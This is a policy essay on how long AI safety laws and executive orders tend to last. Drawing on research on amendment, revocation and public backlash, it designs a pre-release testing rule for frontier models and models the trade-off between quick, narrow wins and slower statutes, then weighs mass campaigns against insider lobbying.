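Maltzman and Shipan (2008), in *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, studied which major laws Congress later amended. Strong, unified coalitions could entrench the policies they preferred, and they produced more durable laws than diverse coalitions did. Durability also depended on whether different parties held the presidency and Congress when the law passed, how far the House and Senate disagreed, later political conditions, and court rulings.

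Ragusa and Birkhead seem to have found the opposite, that Congress was most likely to repeal laws that one united party had passed alone. But they studied only repeal, while Maltzman and Shipan counted any amendment, including one that strengthened the law. A compromise may need frequent repairs because legislators left hard questions open, while a one-party law gives the next majority a reason to repeal it. Since a federal AI law will need votes from both parties for now, its supporters should expect Congress to reopen it and keep some staff and money for that fight.

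Executive orders are easier to undo. *To Revoke or Not Revoke?* (Thrower, 2017) analysed orders that presidents revoked between 1937 and 2013, and found that an order's lifespan depended on its own characteristics and on changes in the political climate. *Between Two Fires* reports that later orders altered half of those issued between 1949 and 2013, and revoked 31 percent. Presidents were less likely to change an earlier order when they faced a hostile or united Congress, or high public disapproval.

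Some of these revocations only cleared away old orders. In 1986 President Reagan cancelled more than 360 at once because his administration considered them obsolete. So the average order is safer than its reputation suggests, but orders on subjects that divide the parties are at greater risk. President Biden's AI order, for example, lasted less than fifteen months.

An executive order's effects can outlast it. In 2015 President Obama ordered police forces to return tracked armoured vehicles, grenade launchers and some other military equipment. President Trump revoked the order in 2017, but by then the Defense Department had scrapped much of the equipment. An order on AI could similarly leave behind a testing laboratory, trained staff and published methods.

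Presidents who act alone may also lose public support. *The Public Cost of Unilateral Action*, by Reeves and Rogowski, reports three survey experiments in which about 1,700 American adults read about invented presidential candidates and their plans. People gave worse ratings when a candidate planned to act alone rather than work through Congress. The difference was largest among people who supported the policy, perhaps because opponents disliked the policy either way. *Unilateral Inaction* (Reeves and Rogowski, 2022) found a similar penalty even when the alternative was no change.

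Other researchers have not found this penalty for acting alone. Goehring and Lowande, in *Public Responses to Unilateral Policymaking*, surveyed 4,350 Americans shortly before the 2020 election, asking about 15 policies and two real presidents, Obama and Trump. People judged a president who signed an order no more harshly than one who worked with Congress. About half of them answered a second survey, in which some read that the policy had failed and others that it had succeeded. Those who read that it had failed were 6 percentage points less likely to approve of how the president had handled it. Lowande and Rogowski (2021), in *Executive Power in Crisis*, also found no penalty in a survey of more than 8,000 adults during the COVID-19 pandemic.

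Invented candidates have no party, which makes it easier to detect a dislike of unilateral action but also makes the experiment less like real politics. Most people would probably judge a real AI order by who signed it and what it did. A successor can revoke an order with a signature, which is the better argument against relying on orders.

### Patashnik's advice on preventing backlash

Patashnik doubts that any design can fully neutralise a policy's opponents while the country is so polarised, but he thinks policymakers can improve their odds. He advises them to wait until a programme is well established before making it more redistributive, to consider whose identity or social standing a reform might threaten, and to rely more on taxes that people barely notice.

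He had social programmes in mind, but most of this applies to safety rules. Lawmakers could begin with duties that companies can meet and make them stricter once the regulator has staff and a track record. They could also avoid insulting the people they regulate. An engineer who might accept a test as ordinary professional practice may resist it if the law's sponsors call her a danger to humanity.

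The advice about taxes is harder to defend. Hiding a rule's cost may prevent anger, but people who don't know what they are paying have not really accepted the rule, and an opposing party may tell them later. Hiding the cost also does little to calm a company, which knows exactly what it pays. Canada's carbon charge suggests that a better use of the same idea is to make the benefit at least as easy to see as the cost.

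### A rule requiring tests before release

Suppose a legislature wants developers to test each new frontier model before release for a few severe dangers, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a power company's computers. A public body would set the tests, and a developer whose model failed would have to fix the problem before releasing the model.

Companies would probably oppose the power to stop a release more than any other part of this rule, and similar bans failed in California and New York. The rule would be easier to pass without that power, but a developer could then publish a failing result and release the model anyway. A compromise would let the testing body hold back a failing model for 60 days at a time and require it to give written reasons for each extension.

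Large developers could pay a fee to have each model tested. If testing cost $5 million and training cost $500 million (both figures are invented), the fee would add only 1 percent to the cost of training. Delay would worry a developer more, because a competitor might release its own model in the meantime. The law could shorten the delay by letting tests start during training and by giving testers a firm deadline. It must then specify whether a developer may release its model if the testers miss that deadline. If so, opponents could disable the rule by cutting the testers' budget, so the fee should go straight to the testing body. Developers should not choose their own testers, since a tester that wants repeat business has a reason to be lenient.

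People can't see the accidents that tests prevent, which was also the trouble with the seat-belt interlock. The testing body could publish a short report on every model, listing the dangers it looked for, what it found and what the developer fixed. A report that a developer had fixed a serious problem before release would give voters something concrete to defend. Officials would need to leave out details that could help an attacker. They should also avoid promising that the tests make AI safe, because Goehring and Lowande found a penalty for failed promises.

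**Phase-in.** In the first year, developers could take the tests and the testing body could publish the results, but only the most dangerous failures would block a release. Like Stockholm's trial, this would let people judge a working rule rather than a forecast. It would also give officials time to correct bad tests before more releases depended on them. But the rule should start soon after it passes, because the AI Act duties that the EU postponed had not yet taken effect. The law should also include basic tests to use until the testing body writes better ones, so that missing standards don't become a reason for delay again.

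A developer whose model failed a test could appeal to a panel of independent specialists, who would repeat the test and could have 30 days to decide. The model would stay unreleased in the meantime, because otherwise every developer would appeal just to release its model while the panel decided. Testers could also catch mistakes by showing engineers a draft result before making it final. If only companies can appeal, testers will learn to fear failing a model more than passing one, so outside researchers with evidence of a missed danger should also be able to ask for a retest.

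**Scheduled review.** Testing methods will go out of date quickly, so the testing body should review them every year and report to the legislature every two or three years. Unlike a review, a sunset clause makes a law expire unless the legislature renews it. This can win over hesitant legislators, but it also lets opponents end the law by blocking the renewal vote. It would be safer to put the duty to test in the statute, with no expiry date, and let the testing body change the details through public rulemaking. By Maltzman and Shipan's measure, a law that Congress keeps strengthening is less stable than one it never amends, so supporters shouldn't treat every amendment as a defeat.

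**Enforcement.** A fine of $1 million would do little to deter a company with billions in revenue, so penalties should grow with the developer's size and with repeated violations. The testing body could give a developer time to correct a late or incomplete form, but no grace period for knowingly releasing a model that had failed. It would need enough specialists to spot a model trained specifically to do well on the tests. Otherwise the rule could stay in force for decades, as the seat-belt chime did, without protecting anyone.

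None of this would satisfy a company that objects to any outside control over its releases. Good design matters more for everyone else, including legislators who are unsure about the rule and competitors who mainly want equal treatment. It also deprives opponents of complaints that other people would find reasonable.

### Should campaigners take a quick, narrow win?

Such a law could take years to design and pass, and a serious accident may happen first. Campaigners who worry about this have a good case for taking whatever rule they can get now. A weak or temporary rule may prevent a disaster, and waiting for broad agreement lets any company with enough lobbyists delay the rule indefinitely.

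A rule can also build support once it is in force, as Ireland's smoking ban did even among smokers. A rule that fails may still help later lawmakers, as Biden's order helped California's.

Those who prefer to wait can reply that most AI safety rules have no benefit as obvious as clean air in a pub, so they may gain opponents faster than supporters. A failed rule can also make the next one harder to pass, as the seat-belt interlock did for airbags. And a narrow win may reduce the pressure for anything better.

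Waiting has its own costs, so the choice depends partly on how long each rule would take to pass and how long it would last. A simple formula allows a comparison. Let p be the chance that a rule passes, d the delay in years before it starts, and h the yearly rate at which governments repeal such rules. The expected number of years of protection within the next H years is

p × (1 − e^(−h(H − d))) / h

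The term e^(−ht) is the chance that the rule is still in force t years after it starts. Adding up these chances over the H − d years that remain gives (1 − e^(−h(H − d)))/h. Multiplying by p allows for the chance that the rule never passes.

We can use invented numbers to compare an executive order, which is likely to be issued and takes effect at once, with a statute, which takes longer and may not pass.

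| | Order | Statute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of adoption (p) | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Delay (d) | 0 years | 2 years |
| Yearly repeal rate (h) | 0.4 | 0.05 |
| Expected protection within 5 years | 1.73 years | 1.39 years |
| Expected protection within 15 years | 2.00 years | 4.78 years |

Over five years, the calculation for the order is 0.8 × (1 − e^(−2))/0.4 = 0.8 × 0.865/0.4 = 1.73. For the statute, it is 0.5 × (1 − e^(−0.15))/0.05 = 0.5 × 0.139/0.05 = 1.39. The two are equal at about six years. Someone who thinks the greatest danger will come within five years should therefore prefer the order, and someone planning for fifteen years should prefer the statute.

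The result depends heavily on the order's repeal rate. At a rate of 0.4, an order has only a 67 percent chance of surviving its first year, which fits a bitterly disputed order near the end of a presidency. If the rate were 0.15, the order would do as well as the statute even over fifteen years. The statute's rate of 0.05 is close to what Berry, Burden and Howell found for young programmes.

Campaigners can also try for both an order and a statute. If the two succeed or fail independently, at least one would be in force for an expected 2.83 years out of five, or 6.38 out of fifteen, which is longer than either would achieve alone. But an order might anger legislators or lead them to think they no longer need to act. Over fifteen years, the order is still worth having unless it reduces the statute's chance of passing from 50 percent to below about 32 percent.

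The formula leaves out a good deal:

- It treats a strict rule and a feeble one as equal, and ignores both enforcement and gradual weakening.
- It counts every year the same. In the first two years the order provides 1.10 expected years of protection and the statute none, which matters a lot if the danger is close.
- It assumes a steady risk of repeal. An order signed on a president's first day is fairly safe for four years, which could be worth up to 3.2 expected years (0.8 × 4) instead of the 1.60 that the formula gives. An order signed in the last month may be gone in weeks.
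- It has no place for backlash, or for support that grows as people get used to a rule.

### When a weak rule reduces safety

Lawmakers can nearly always win acceptance by asking for less, as California did with SB 53, but they risk passing a rule that changes nothing. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) uses game theory to show that a weak rule can even make AI less safe than no rule would.

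In the model, a developer builds a general-purpose AI system and a specialist adapts it for a particular use, such as health care. The developer first chooses how much to invest in performance and safety. The specialist then adds to both, sells the product and shares the revenue with the developer. A regulator can set a minimum level of safety for the developer's system, the final product, or both.

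If the regulator sets a minimum safety level only for the final product, the developer can spend less on safety because it knows the specialist must make up the difference. A high minimum still raises safety, as long as the specialist doesn't give up on the product. But if the minimum is below the level the two companies would have reached without it, the specialist may stop at the minimum, leaving the product less safe.

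This simple example uses invented numbers and leaves out performance. Each unit of safety in the final product earns 1 in revenue, which the two companies split equally. A company that adds x units of safety pays x² and receives 0.5x in revenue from them. Without a rule, it makes the most profit by adding 0.25 units.

| Rule | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
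| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Final product must reach 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.200 | 0.040 |
| Developer's system must reach 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.185 | 0.213 |
| Developer 0.30 and final product 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.210 | 0.210 |

In the second row, the developer earns 0.200 by adding nothing, because the law forces the specialist up to 0.40. If the developer had added 0.25 as before, it would have earned 0.188. Safety falls from 0.50 to 0.40, and the specialist bears the whole cost.

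The last row shows the other main finding of Laufer and colleagues, that a stronger rule on both companies can leave both better off. Without a rule, each company holds back on safety work because it pays the full cost and gets only part of the revenue. The rule assures each that the other will do its share. Companies in this position would have a reason to defend the rule, which makes this the most hopeful result here for anyone who wants a rule to last.

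Laufer and colleagues prove that this backfiring occurs in a broad class of games with costs like these. It can happen when a rule covers only the specialist or both companies, but never when it covers only the developer. The testing rule above applies to developers, so in this model even a weak version would not backfire. The finding is more worrying for laws that put most of their duties on the organisations that use AI, such as Colorado's 2026 act, although that act no longer sets anything like a minimum level of safety.

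In the model, safety is a single number that a regulator can measure, and companies obey because the penalties are strict. Real developers also worry about lawsuits and their reputation, which could stop them from cutting safety work to nothing. No one has yet shown an actual AI law backfiring this way. Still, the model gives lawmakers reason to check, before they accept a compromise, whether the minimum is higher than what companies already do and whether it covers the company best placed to fix the problem.

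### Mass campaigns or insider lobbying?

Lawmakers will resist weak compromises more firmly if someone is pressing them to. AI safety campaigners disagree about whether that pressure should come from experts who talk to officials or from a large public movement.

*Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, a September 2025 post by Leicht, argues that good AI policy changes too fast for a movement. If campaigners had rallied people around a pause at the level of GPT-4, or around a threshold of 10²⁵ calculations, the demand would soon have become unworkable, and supporters tend to see a change of demand as a betrayal. Road-safety campaigners could move from seat belts to speed limits because everyone could follow the number of deaths, but there is no such count for the risk of an AI catastrophe.

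Leicht also expected more popular causes to take over the movement. People join because they fear for their jobs or dislike technology companies, and leaders who need their support will adopt their priorities. Politicians could then satisfy the movement with a law that does little about severe risks.

His third worry was credibility. Leicht thinks the Senate rejected the 2025 ban on state AI laws partly because senators believed the public's opposition was genuine. If wealthy donors had organised that opposition, supporters of the ban could have dismissed it as fake. Critics could also blame moderate experts for what the most extreme protesters did, especially if the same donors paid for both. He preferred small groups that speak for particular people on particular issues, such as Encode, which combined youth advocacy with work on laws against child sexual abuse material.

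The main reply is that insiders have had their chance. In Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First calls Leicht's view a kind of "anti-politics". He argues that Congress will eventually pass something on AI, and that organised groups will decide what it contains. Experts can't match the industry's money, so they need allies with votes. John Sherman, who runs a nonprofit that warns the public about extinction risk, thinks campaigners should start from what people already worry about, such as their children or a nearby data centre.

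Some evidence supports Sherman's approach. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, and messages about extinction had the least in every demographic group. Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI risk. A message test also can't resolve Leicht's doubt about whether people who respond to a message about jobs would later defend a rule about biological weapons.

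Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* similarly points out that striking screenwriters, neighbours of a data centre and superintelligence researchers have little in common. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* nevertheless recommends that campaigners go to unions, churches and town halls and look for shared concerns, such as the concentration of power. *AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause* sensibly argues that campaigners cannot avoid politics if they want treaties or controls on computing power, but that they would lose allies without any benefit by taking sides on immigration or the Middle East.

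Both sides can cite events from 2026. A protest outside Anthropic's office in March drew at most a couple of hundred people, which does not suggest a movement out of control. On April 10 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who had reportedly posted 34 messages on the public chat server of PauseAI, a group that wants to pause AI development. PauseAI condemned the attack, but Leicht had feared that opponents would use this kind of connection. Transformer's article argues that political organising gives angry people a better outlet than violence, and notes that decades of climate activism did not bring a matching rise in attacks on oil executives.

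The two methods may suit different tasks. *Public anti-AI sentiment can be useful* argues that public opinion is better at stopping things than at starting new ones. The Senate's vote on the 2025 ban fits this, since the public only had to say no. Writing a good test for a frontier model, however, takes specialists, and few voters will follow the details. The article also admits that public hostility can backfire and produce badly designed laws.

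Leicht's small groups seem best suited to keeping a rule in force, because they have permanent staff and members who care about one subject. People who mobilize only for a vote will probably no longer be active when the testing body publishes its second set of rules. But a parents' group has little reason to defend a test for biological weapons. It might defend the testing body if the law also required developers to check how their models respond to children in distress. That requirement would raise developers' costs. It would also broaden the rule, which is how Leicht expects a safety campaign to lose its focus.
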